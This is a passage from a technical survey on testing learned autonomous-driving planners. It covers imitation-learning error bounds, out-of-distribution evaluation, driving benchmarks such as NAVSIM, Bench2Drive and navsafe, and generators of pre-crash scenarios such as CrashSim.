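Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the planner chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the states that the demonstrator visited. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and J the expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then:

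J(planner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives an error bound for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. The planner makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers and does badly for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summed over all t, the expected number of bad steps is at most T²ε, and never more than T.

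At ten decisions a second, T is 100 over 10 seconds. If ε is 0.001, the sum is 4.9 bad steps, within the limit of 10. Over 20 seconds the sum is 18.8, so doubling the time nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. If each error affected only its own step, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The result depends on assumptions that driving only partly meets. One is that the planner starts in the same kinds of states as the demonstrator. NHTSA's braking tests start with a driver who has failed to react, so the bound gives no guarantee in those tests for a planner trained on competent driving.

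The bound also counts every difference from the demonstrator as an error. This works for discrete choices but not for steering angles, which never match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, with continuous actions, a small deviation can grow by a constant factor at each step. The proof uses a constructed worst case, so it doesn't establish that cars behave that way.

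However, many errors are recoverable. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) suppose the demonstrator could take over after any single mistake and keep its extra cost below u. If ε is now the error rate in the states the *planner* reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to time. For a slight drift in a wide lane, u is small. For a car traveling at 80 km/h, 20 meters from a stopped truck, u is as large as it can be, because no driver could stop in time.

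One remedy, DAgger, is to let the planner drive, have an expert give the right action for each state it reaches, and retrain the planner with these examples added to its training data. This is practical in a simulator, but on a public road it would be irresponsible to let a planner approach a stopped truck too fast in order to collect examples.

### Testing whether the gap matters

The most direct check is to remove a scenario type from the training data, retrain the planner, and compare it with the original on the same unseen examples of that type. The type is out of distribution for the retrained planner if nothing close to it remains in the training data. The retrained planner may still have learned enough from similar scenes to handle the type, and the comparison shows whether it performs worse.

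Unfamiliar scenes are easy to confuse with difficult ones. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes for danger, including the danger that would have arisen if a road user had continued at the same speed. They held out the highest-scoring 20 percent as an out-of-distribution test set. The table shows the results for MTR, a leading model for predicting road users' paths. Collisions are the average number per path.

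| | Ordinary scenes | Held-out dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance error, MTR | 0.72 m | 0.74 m |
| Collisions, MTR's predicted paths | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Collisions, recorded paths | 0.005 | 0.017 |

On the held-out dangerous scenes, the distance error barely changes, but the collision rate more than doubles. Collisions between the recorded paths more than triple, so these scenes are harder for any model. Weighting MTR's two collision rates by 80 and 20 percent gives about 0.055. A version of MTR trained on a random sample that included dangerous scenes had a rate of about 0.061 on a random mix. Leaving out the dangerous scenes therefore doesn't seem to have made the model worse overall, and much of the increase in collisions probably reflects the difficulty of the held-out scenes. This comparison is rough because the number of road users varies between scenes.

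Stoler and colleagues then retrained MTR to give more weight to dangerous situations and to avoid collisions. The collision rate in the held-out scenes fell to 0.086, but the distance error rose to 0.89 meters. As with planners A and B above, choosing by average error would have favored the model with more collisions.

Small samples are another problem. If a planner crashes in 2 of 20 test events and its retrained version crashes in 6 of 20, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the two were equally good. A developer also can't hold out a scenario type that the data never contained, so testing that type requires staged or simulated events.

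A cheaper check avoids retraining. A program turns each scene into a list of numbers, φ(x), and finds the nearest training scene:

distance(x) = min over i of ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

A large distance suggests an unfamiliar scene, but the distance depends on what φ captures. If φ comes from a single camera image, a stopped car 31 meters ahead gives nearly the same numbers whether the vehicle carrying the camera is moving at 20 km/h or 80 km/h, although only the higher speed makes it an emergency. An irrelevant change can also have more effect than a relevant one. Yang and colleagues darkened camera frames to resemble night and, separately, erased a pedestrian from them. For every model, darkening the frames moved the planned path at least twice as far, on average, as erasing the pedestrian.

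A scene's distance from the training data doesn't measure its danger. SafeShift includes a split that separates scenes by features such as lane shape. On that split, MTR's collision rate was lower for the supposedly unfamiliar group than for the familiar one (0.051 against 0.060).

Many detectors look for unfamiliar objects instead of unfamiliar scenes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives debris, animals and unusual vehicles as examples, and describes a benchmark that inserts strange objects into ordinary street images. Such a detector may find a mattress in the lane, but it isn't designed to flag an ordinary sedan, however fast the ego vehicle is approaching it.

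A third check uses the model's uncertainty. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) introduced a planner that estimates the uncertainty caused by a lack of data, and reported that it could detect and recover from distribution shifts in nuScenes and in a simulator. One version requests help from an expert when it is uncertain.

A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. But models trained on the same logs can make the same mistake. Suppose five planners were trained only on gentle braking, and each is driving at 80 km/h with a stopped car 31 meters ahead. If all five brake at 3 m/s², their disagreement is close to zero, even though each hits the car at about 63 km/h.

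Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, instead monitor how wrong a model's predictions of other road users turn out to be. They build on a standard method called CUSUM, which adds up errors over time so that a run of moderate errors can trigger an alarm:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + errorₜ − allowance), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold

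Prediction errors tend to fall into separate low and high groups depending on the traffic, so their version adapts the threshold to the current group. They report faster detection and fewer false alarms than earlier methods. The method is useful for detecting a driver who behaves strangely, but the error is known only after that driver has moved. It also can't help much with a stopped vehicle, whose future position is the easiest to predict.

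### When the place or the camera is new

A planner may do worse on a held-out scenario because its training data don't include the location. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examines NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings. NAVSIM gives a planner one moment of a recorded drive and scores the path it plans for the next 4 seconds from 0 to 100, based on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In NAVSIM's first version, 89.6 percent of test scenes lie within 4 meters of a training scene.

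The researchers made a new split in which training and test scenes come from different places. They then compared planners trained on each split, using 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. In the table, negative losses are gains, and the last two columns divide the scenes by whether a training drive in the original split had passed the same spot in the same direction.

| Planner | Original split | Separate places | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
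|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Baseline without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The planners with sensors lost points mainly at places that would otherwise have been in their training data. If DiffusionDrive had trained on drives through the same place, it could map the road outside its cameras' view almost as accurately as the road within it.

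Some scenarios occur in only a few places, which can distort hold-out tests. If a dataset contains three roundabouts, removing every roundabout scene also removes those three places from the training data. A 5-point drop in the planner's score could then come entirely from losing the location data. A planner can also handle a held-out scenario well partly because it was trained on other drives along the same road. A fair test keeps other drives through the same places in both training sets, with and without the scenario.

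Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) report contrary evidence in *Driving on Memory*. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the planner there on NAVSIM's second version, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, and they concluded that memorized locations are unlikely to explain its performance. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes and found losses of about 11 points in Pittsburgh. It is still unclear whether memory helps on the artificially rendered views that NAVSIM's second version also uses. For recorded scenes, the evidence for a location effect is strong, since the effect appears in three planners of different designs and is much weaker in a baseline that can't recognize a place.

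A benchmark score can also fail to reveal a missing scenario. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with memories of earlier drives through the same spot, which gave it information about the road but not about current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras. A benchmark that requires so little reaction to other road users could show no drop in score after a developer removes every emergency from the training data. In another simulator's safety tests, which insert additional road users, DrivoR scored 28.1 without cameras and 53.8 with them.

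Cameras cause similar confusion. Yang and colleagues tested how their six models responded to pedestrians near the ego vehicle's path in nuScenes. In the table, the benefit of seeing the pedestrian is scored from −1 to 1, and the human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57. The table's collision rate is for planned paths when the researchers set the speed to 8 m/s (29 km/h).

| Model | Main training data | nuScenes frames | Planned distance relative to human | Benefit of seeing the pedestrian | Collision rate |
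|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | NAVSIM | Out of distribution | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | NAVSIM | Out of distribution | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | NAVSIM | Out of distribution | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1% |
| SimLingo | Simulator | Out of distribution | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5% |
| AutoVLA | nuPlan and nuScenes | In distribution | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA's fleet data and public datasets | In distribution | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2% |

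NAVSIM and nuScenes both include Boston and Singapore, so neither city was new to the three models trained on NAVSIM. Much of the difference was in the camera setup, and the researchers had to crop and resize the nuScenes images to resemble the models' usual input. Training on simulated images further handicapped SimLingo. A pedestrian in front of a car was hardly a new scenario for any of the models.

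The labels also don't predict the results. Seeing the pedestrian barely helped the two models that had trained on nuScenes material, and AutoVLA's paths hit the pedestrian four times as often as DiffusionDrive's. DiffusionDrive did better largely because its planned paths covered only half the distance that the human driver drove.

The models did no better when the cameras were familiar. In NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, which were out of distribution only for SimLingo, there were 787 cases in which a path planned without seeing the pedestrian would have come within 1 meter of them. Seeing the pedestrian led to real avoidance in 15 of these cases (1.9 percent).

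These were open-loop tests, so the models could not correct themselves as the pedestrian got closer. In many cases the researchers also replaced the recorded speed with 4 or 8 m/s, and that combination of image and speed may have been unfamiliar to every model. Even so, "in distribution" only describes the source of the data, and a model may not have learned the right response from it.

### Rare or out of distribution

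Some engineers would call most of the missing NHTSA scenarios *long-tail*, meaning rare but known, and keep "out of distribution" for things a model has never encountered. They have a good statistical argument. If the training data are a fair sample of the traffic a planner will meet, an emergency that occurs once in a million scenes is equally rare in both. The planner has too few examples of the emergency, but the distribution has not shifted between training and use.

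Developers can address a long-tail scenario by searching more logs and reweighting the examples, as described earlier, but a scenario with no examples requires new data or a narrower ODD. In *SafeShift*, Stoler and colleagues blur the distinction between long-tail and out-of-distribution scenarios by labeling one scene in five "out of distribution" as a stand-in for long-tail events.

The strict usage has its own difficulty because no scene repeats exactly, so whether the training data include an emergency depends on how similar two scenes must be to count as the same. The emergency at 80 km/h is rare if any stopped car counts, but it may be entirely new if the speed and the gap must also match. The purpose of the assessment matters too. A track test makes the emergency certain to happen, so even a scenario that is as rare in the training data as on the road is far more common in the test.

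For many commercial systems, outsiders can't determine whether a scenario is out of distribution because they can't see all the training data. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 partly on its internal fleet data, for example, and a scenario absent from every public dataset could appear there thousands of times or never. Critics of the label are right that an outsider who calls such a scenario "out of distribution" is guessing.

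An assessor should therefore choose the description that matches the available evidence:

| What the assessor knows about the training data | Description | What to ask the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| They contain the scenario, including severe events | Long-tail | The number of independent events, and results for this scenario alone |
| They contain it only in mild form | Familiar scene, out-of-distribution response | Closed-loop tests at the missing speeds and gaps |
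| A proper search found no examples | Out of distribution for this planner | Tests of the scenario before deployment, or an ODD that excludes it |
| They are secret | Unknown | Event counts from the developer, and tests with details the developer doesn't know in advance |

Under the strict reading, an assessor who finds three severe examples in the training data would move a scenario from the third row to the first. This move shouldn't lower the standard of evidence, since three examples can't cover the range of speeds and distances. Under the broad reading, the assessor has to state how few examples count as "low density", or the developer can't know when the data contain enough.

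An assessor who can't see the training data can still judge the vehicle by its behavior. If the vehicle hits the stopped car in 3 of 10 runs, the assessor can't tell whether the training data lacked such events or the vehicle learned badly from thousands of them. The developer needs to know which, because the fixes differ, but the failures are reason enough to keep the vehicle off roads where it would encounter that situation.

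## Testing learned planners on scripted and hand-picked scenarios

Anyone who can run a planner can test it in NHTSA's crash situations, even without access to its training data. Researchers have mostly done this by scripting the situations in a simulator or by searching recorded drives for similar ones. A script can stage the dangerous moment itself, but with simulated sensors and road users. Recorded drives provide real sensor data and real people, although the driver nearly always avoided danger.

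### Scripted scenarios in CARLA

Most scripted tests of learned planners run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) chose eight pre-crash scenarios that they attribute to NHTSA: an obstacle on a straight road, an obstacle during a turn, a lane change, passing another vehicle, a red-light runner, an unprotected left turn, a right turn and a negotiated crossing. They laid out ten routes for each scenario, with different roads and surroundings.

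Four programs then searched for dangerous versions of each route. Two treated the other road users as attackers, for example by moving a cyclist's starting position until the vehicle under test hit the cyclist. The other two kept to traffic rules or physical limits. This produced 2,352 test scenarios, about 29 per route.

SafeBench is now mainly of historical interest, because the four driving agents it tested predate the planners that researchers compare today. Those agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The eight scenarios also leave out loss of control and road departure. SafeBench is still useful for its finding that agents faced a trade-off between doing well in ordinary traffic and doing well in the dangerous scenarios.

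The CARLA Leaderboard provides standard routes and scenarios for the same simulator. Its scenarios seem to be linked to NHTSA's typology, but only loosely. *CLEAR* (2026), for example, describes the CARLA benchmark longest6 v2 as having "pre-crash, safety critical scenarios" of seven types, spread over 36 routes. Seven types can cover only a small part of NHTSA's list of 37. Stating what share of crashes such a benchmark represents would require a table that matches its scenarios to NHTSA's.

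The same applies to Bench2Drive, which has become the usual closed-loop test for planners that work directly from camera images. It runs under version 2.0 of the Leaderboard, according to *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) describes it as having 44 scenarios with five routes each, or 220 routes in all. Each route is about 150 meters long and contains one scenario, so the benchmark covers about 33 km of driving. Bench2Drive groups its results by five abilities (merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs), which are closer to behavioral competencies than to crash types.

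The main measures are a driving score from 0 to 100, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, and a success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction. The table shows planners' scores from *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). All of these planners learned from simulated driving by an "expert", a program that is given the true position of everything in the scene.

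| Planner | Expert that produced the training data | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Think2Drive | 42.4 | 15.0% |
| UniAD | Think2Drive | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| UniAD with a new planning component | Think2Drive | 74.3 | 49.1% |
| SparseDriveV2 | Think2Drive | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| SimLingo | PDM-Lite | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| TFv6 | PDM-Lite, limited to what the planner's cameras can see | 94.7 | 82.1% |

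Think2Drive learned to drive by reinforcement learning, while PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules. In three runs of one hard-braking scenario, PDM-Lite drove at exactly the same speeds each time, but Think2Drive's speeds varied by about 3 m/s on average. A planner that imitates Think2Drive is therefore trained on different speeds for nearly the same scene.

Both versions of UniAD in the table learned from the same expert's driving, but in the second the researchers replaced the part that chooses the path and speed. The new part rates each possible speed separately, for instance by how hard the car would have to brake to stop at a red light. The success rate tripled. Some of the gain may come from a different steering controller, but it clearly doesn't come from new scenarios. A planner can fail in a situation that its training data contain, so a low score in a scenario isn't evidence that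 the scenario was out of distribution.

Results by ability are available for some of these planners. *MAPLE* (2026) lists them as success rates, in percent:

| Planner | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Giving way | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 8.9 | 9.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| DriveAdapter | 28.4 | 28.4 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| SimLingo | 54.0 | 57.0 | 88.3 | 53.3 | 82.5 |

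SimLingo handles most of the emergency braking routes but only about half of those that require merging, overtaking or giving way, where the planner has to judge what other drivers will do. An assessor who looked only at SimLingo's driving score of 85 would miss this weakness.

*Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024) also uses NHTSA's groups, but it is a simulated dataset for training and testing perception in bad weather, not for testing planners. Karvat and Givigi chose pedestrian, cyclist, opposite-direction and crossing-path crashes from NHTSA's nine groups of 2019 because these crashes are often deadly and poor visibility plays a relatively large part in them. They left out control loss, although weather was the main factor in 44 percent of those crashes, because they wanted failures of perception rather than control.

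Adver-City models five road layouts, such as a rural bend and an urban intersection, based on where crashes in the four groups happen. Using each layout with two levels of traffic and 11 combinations of weather and daylight gives 110 scenarios. The crash data determined the roads but not the vehicles' movements, so Adver-City is a poor source of pre-crash scenarios even though it draws on NHTSA's typology.

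### A car that ignores its sensors

A closed-loop score is informative only if bad driving scores low. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) checked this with a simulated car that ignores its cameras, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers toward the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, this car scored 48.6, while the learned planners UniAD and VAD scored 53.4 and 52.4. It completed two of the ten routes without an infraction, and UniAD and VAD each completed three.

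Part of the reason is that Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns the planner's proposed path into steering, ignores that path under certain conditions and steers toward the next route point instead. In some scenarios, it did so in more than half of the frames. This may cancel a swerve around an obstacle or correct a drift that would otherwise have grown.

When the researchers switched this off, UniAD's score fell to 19.8 and it completed no routes cleanly, while VAD's score hardly changed. Of the eight models they examined, only these two use the default controller, so the problem doesn't explain the high scores of newer planners such as TFv6.

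The tests also gave the planners unfamiliar directions. In training, the route point was usually about 5 meters ahead of the car, but in UniAD's test runs the median distance was 65 meters. Moving the point to a familiar distance raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. The distant route points were out-of-distribution input unrelated to the scenario, like the resized camera images in the nuScenes tests by Yang and colleagues.

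Bench2Drive's original comfort score is best ignored. Across eight models, it correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still, because a stationary car never brakes or turns too sharply.

### navsafe: real frames in ten categories

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, looked for hard scenes in real recordings. They started with the 12,146 test frames of NAVSIM, the benchmark that scores a planner's path for the next 4 seconds, and repeated the following cycle:

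1. Sort the clips by the average score of Hydra-MDP, then a leading planner.
2. Have people view the clips and assign frames to existing or new categories.
3. Add more examples to the categories.
4. Use NHTSA's 2007 list to define types of scenario that are still missing.
5. Sort the clips again and start over.

They ended up with 229 frames in ten categories, a set they call navsafe. It uses NAVSIM's scoring formula, in which each part runs from 0 to 1 and the result is given as a percentage:

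score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A zero in either of the first two parts makes the whole score zero. The time-to-collision part checks whether, at any point on its planned path, the car would hit something within 1 second if it kept its speed and direction.

The next table shows the results, with the closest NHTSA crash type for each category. The "motion only" planner receives the car's speed, its acceleration and whether to turn, but no information about its surroundings. The human scores are for the paths the drivers took.

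| Category | Closest crash type | Frames | Motion only | Hydra-MDP | Centaur | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | None | 7 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 76.5 | 96.4 |
| Yellow light | None | 23 | 22.7 | 34.3 | 65.0 | 97.6 |
| Exit ramp | None | 45 | 26.0 | 37.7 | 61.4 | 95.2 |
| Unprotected left turn | Left turn across oncoming traffic | 28 | 8.9 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 94.3 |
| Entry ramp | None | 51 | 37.7 | 65.5 | 75.0 | 97.2 |
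| Uncommon traffic sign | None | 12 | 28.0 | 59.6 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| Overtaking with a lane change | Changing lanes | 8 | 35.0 | 43.3 | 83.6 | 94.1 |
| Area without lanes, such as a parking lot | None | 5 | 8.8 | 38.1 | 79.8 | 93.7 |
| Bad weather | None | 39 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 90.7 |
| Yielding, for example to pedestrians | Pedestrian | 11 | 22.1 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 91.5 |

Only three of the ten categories resemble a pre-crash type, and they contain 47 of the 229 frames. A roundabout is a road layout and bad weather is a condition, and like construction zones, neither determines a crash's type. Sima and colleagues mention "Lead Vehicle Stopped" as an example of a common NHTSA type, but navsafe has no category for it or any other rear-end crash, nor for control loss, road departure or head-on conflicts. Navsafe is a set of frames that are hard for planners, and only some labels draw on NHTSA's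 list, so a good score on it is not evidence that a planner can handle NHTSA's scenarios.

The frames also aren't emergencies for a human driver. Human paths score above 90 in every category, and the recordings come from the same ordinary driving as the rest of NAVSIM. The low scores are still informative. Hydra-MDP, for example, scored 38 on exit ramps, where human drivers had no particular difficulty.

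The Centaur method adjusts a planner while it is driving. Hydra-MDP rates thousands of possible paths and picks the highest-rated one. Centaur takes 100 of these paths, groups them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the groups. An even spread means that the planner is uncertain. Centaur then makes a small change to the planner's parameters that would have reduced this uncertainty in the last few frames.

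The comparison with Hydra-MDP is biased toward Centaur by an unknown amount because the researchers used Hydra-MDP's scores to find the frames, and any planner will look weak on a set chosen partly for its failures. The scores of Latent TransFuser, a camera-only planner, suggest roughly how large this effect is. On the full NAVSIM test, it scores about 84 to Hydra-MDP's 91. But when each navsafe category is weighted by its number of frames, Latent TransFuser averages 58 and Hydra-MDP only 49. *Centaur* lists an overall score of 56.5 for Hydra-MDP, which matches neither a simple nor a frame-weighted average of its category scores.

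The spread of ratings can also be used to warn that the planner is about to fail. On the full NAVSIM test, it flagged 63 percent of the frames in which Hydra-MDP scored zero. Zero-scoring frames made up 15.6 percent of the total, and the warning was correct for 73.6 percent of all frames, so only about one flagged frame in three was a real failure. The planner was fairly confident in the other 37 percent of its failures, which fits the earlier point that a model trained on the wrong examples can be confidently wrong.

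### Scoring a path by human ratings

NAVSIM's formula needs the positions of the other road users, which makes it impractical for some unusual hazards. Xu and colleagues at Waymo therefore had trained raters score possible paths in their long-tail dataset, WOD-E2E. The raters view a scene at its critical moment and choose three possible 5-second paths, at least one of them good. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety problem, a traffic violation or a late reaction, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.

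The resulting Rater Feedback Score measures how close a planner's path comes to these three paths. At speeds of 11 m/s (40 km/h) and above, a planned position may differ from the rated path by up to 4 meters lengthwise and 1 meter sideways after 3 seconds, and by 7.2 and 1.8 meters after 5 seconds. At lower speeds the limits shrink, to half at a crawl. Within them, the planner gets the rated path's full score. Outside them, the score falls quickly:

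score = rating × 0.1^(r − 1)

where r is the error divided by the permitted error, in whichever direction is worse. A path that is 9 meters too long after 5 seconds has r = 1.25, so a rating of 10 falls to 5.6. The planner keeps the best result from the three rated paths, averaged over the two times, and never gets less than 4.

The lengthwise limits are so loose that a path can earn full points even if it leads to a collision. Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h and the top-rated path brakes at 3 m/s² to stop 2 meters behind a truck. A planner that brakes at 2.6 m/s² would need 5 more meters to stop and would hit the truck at about 14 km/h. It would still get all 10 points because its path is within the limits at both times. The score is better at showing whether a planner chose the right maneuver than whether it left enough room.

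The minimum of 4 also compresses the results. A planner that got 10 points in two thirds of the scenes and was nowhere near any rated path in the remaining third would average 8.0. The best scores that Xu and colleagues report from the 2025 challenge are in that region:

| Planner | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | WOD-E2E and CoVLA | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | WOD-E2E and nuPlan | 7.78 |
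| HMVLM | WOD-E2E only | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | WOD-E2E, CARLA, NAVSIM and other Waymo data | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | WOD-E2E, nuPlan and nuScenes | 7.56 |

More datasets didn't reliably mean a higher score, since HMVLM did better with one dataset than AutoVLA with three. A simpler explanation for Poutine's lead is that its developers used the Rater Feedback Score itself as the reward in the last stage of training, while AutoVLA's used the distance from the recorded path. Reinforcement learning improved both planners, but Poutine gained much more. Poutine may drive better, but it is also the only one of the five planners known to have been trained to maximize the score used to compare them.

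### WaymoQA: selected by crash type, tested by questions

*WaymoQA* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used NHTSA's scenario types to find candidate scenes in WOD-E2E, and people then decided which scenes and moments were safety-critical. Seven annotators wrote 35,000 questions and answers about them. Many questions come in two stages. For example, a model must first answer that it can avoid a parked motorcycle by crossing the center line, and then that it must return to its lane before an oncoming vehicle arrives.

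*WaymoQA* gives the number of NHTSA types as 47 and cites the 2007 report, which lists 37. The 2019 revision lists 36, so it doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is a misprint, but someone may have counted the 46 definitions in the 2007 coding rules and added the combined "Other" category. Neither would change the results, but anyone repeating the selection would need to know which list the researchers used.

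The table shows the percentage of correct answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL is a general vision-language model, and the third row shows the same model after training on WaymoQA.

| | Images, normal | Images, safety-critical | Video, normal | Video, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.7 | 64.5 | 79.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 68.1 | 61.1 | 72.7 | 49.5 |
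| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), trained on WaymoQA | 74.9 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| Human experts | 96.1 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 |

Both untrained models do worse on dangerous scenes than on normal ones, while people do equally well on the two. Training helps most where the models were weakest. To check that this wasn't just the effect of more driving questions, Yu and colleagues also trained the model on normal scenes only. It scored 5.6 points lower on safety-critical questions than the model trained on the full set. This is good evidence that examples of dangerous scenes themselves help, at least for answering questions about them.

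The 6,415 test questions come from only 54 driving scenarios, so the sample of situations is much smaller than the number of questions. The results are also grouped by type of question, such as prediction or planning, so they don't show whether a model does better with lane changes than with pedestrians, for example.

A model that answers questions correctly may still drive badly. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on both WaymoQA and recorded paths had a Rater Feedback Score of 6.91, compared with 6.37 for one trained on the paths alone. In Bench2Drive, the model trained with WaymoQA completed two routes instead of one, both on a set of 12 random routes (16.7 percent, up from 8.3) and on a set of 16 safety-critical ones (12.5 percent, up from 6.2). The researchers call this preliminary evidence, and a difference of one route in each set could easily be due to chance.

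### Reading the scores

Navsafe and the Rater Feedback Score are both open-loop, so neither tests whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. Results on Bench2Drive suggest how much this can matter, because researchers have tested the same planners there in both open and closed loop. According to *MAPLE*, UniAD's paths averaged 0.73 meters from the expert's over 2 seconds, while those of an older planner, TCP-traj, averaged 1.70 meters. But TCP-traj had the higher closed-loop driving score, 59.9 against UniAD's 45.8.

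Closed-loop tests have a different weakness, which is that the other road users may not behave realistically. In SafeBench, some road users follow paths chosen to cause a collision, whereas a real driver who saw the danger would usually brake. The share of these tests that end in a crash therefore can't be converted into a crash rate on the road. Scripts can also make a test too easy. If a van at the roadside always hides a pedestrian, a planner can pass by learning to brake for vans. NAVSIM's road users repeat what they did in the recording, so the car behind won't slow down if the planner brakes earlier than the human driver did.

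Most of the categories are also too small to rank planners. In navsafe, one frame whose score drops from 100 to 0 lowers the parking-lot score by 20 points and the yielding score by 9. Centaur's apparent loss of 12 points on yielding could be due to two frames. Bench2Drive has five routes per scenario, and a planner that completes all five could still have a true failure rate as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Even the success rate over all 220 routes is uncertain by about 5 points either way. TFv6's was 82.1 percent in one published evaluation and 85.9 percent in another.

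A test measures how a planner copes with novelty only if the planner hasn't trained on the same kind of situation. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Bench2Drive's official training set contains 10,000 clips covering 44 interactive scenarios, the same number as in the test. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds that models train in some of the test towns, and compares this to a robotaxi that operates only in a familiar area. TFv6's high score is therefore good evidence that a planner can learn dangerous scenarios when it has plenty of examples, but it is little help in predicting how the same planner would do in a scenario missing from its training data.

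A developer could find that out with the hold-out test described earlier. Five routes would be too few, but a simulator can produce hundreds more by varying the speeds, gaps and locations. No search of recorded driving could supply that many.

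## Generating the missing scenarios for testing and training

Most generators start from a recorded scene and change what one other road user does, leaving the map and much of the traffic as recorded. Researchers call this road user the attacker, although it may represent a driver who wasn't looking.

Suppose a recording shows the ego vehicle following a car at 54 km/h (15 m/s) with a gap of 20 meters, and nothing happens. A generator can make this scene dangerous in four steps:

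1. *Choose a conflict type that the scene allows.* There is a car ahead, so "Lead Vehicle Decelerating" fits.
2. *Change the attacker's path.* The car ahead now brakes at 5 m/s² and stops after 22.5 meters.
3. *Check the motion.* The attacker must not brake or turn harder than a real car can, leave the road or hit anyone else.
4. *Check that a competent driver could avoid the crash.* If the driver takes 1 second to react, the ego vehicle covers 15 meters in that time. This leaves 20 + 22.5 − 15 = 27.5 meters, and stopping within them takes 4.1 m/s², which is firm but possible.

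If the recorded gap had been 5 meters, the driver would have needed to brake at 9 m/s² or more, which is harder than a hard stop on dry pavement. Almost every planner would crash in that scene, so it couldn't be used to tell good planners from bad ones.

The attacker's behavior matters too, because a generator that optimizes only for collisions tends to produce ramming. Peng and colleagues found that attackers from two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, mostly accelerated into the conflict. In real crashes, drivers braked harder as the impact approached.

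### CrashSim: copying the motion of real crashes

Peng and colleagues built their generator, CrashSim, to make the seconds before impact more realistic. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, receives an overhead picture and a written description of a nuScenes scene, along with statistics on real crash types. It picks a vehicle that could plausibly become dangerous and a maneuver for it.
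2. A search program finds a similar event in a library of reconstructed SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes. The library sorts these into 16 types derived from NHTSA's list and divides them into 8-second windows. The first 2 seconds serve for matching and the other 6 for copying.
3. CrashSim copies how far the real vehicle moved and turned in each half second, starting from the attacker's position in the new scene. It also copies when the danger arose, when the driver responded and when the vehicles collided.
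4. A diffusion model, trained on nuScenes, generates the paths of the surrounding vehicles. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until plausible traffic remains. In the last few steps, CrashSim steers the attacker toward the copied motion and a collision, with penalties for leaving the road or hitting other vehicles.
5. CrashSim generates several versions and keeps the one that best meets these aims.

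The ego vehicle follows its recorded path while CrashSim generates the scene. In a test, a planner takes over the ego vehicle and chooses a new path every half second.

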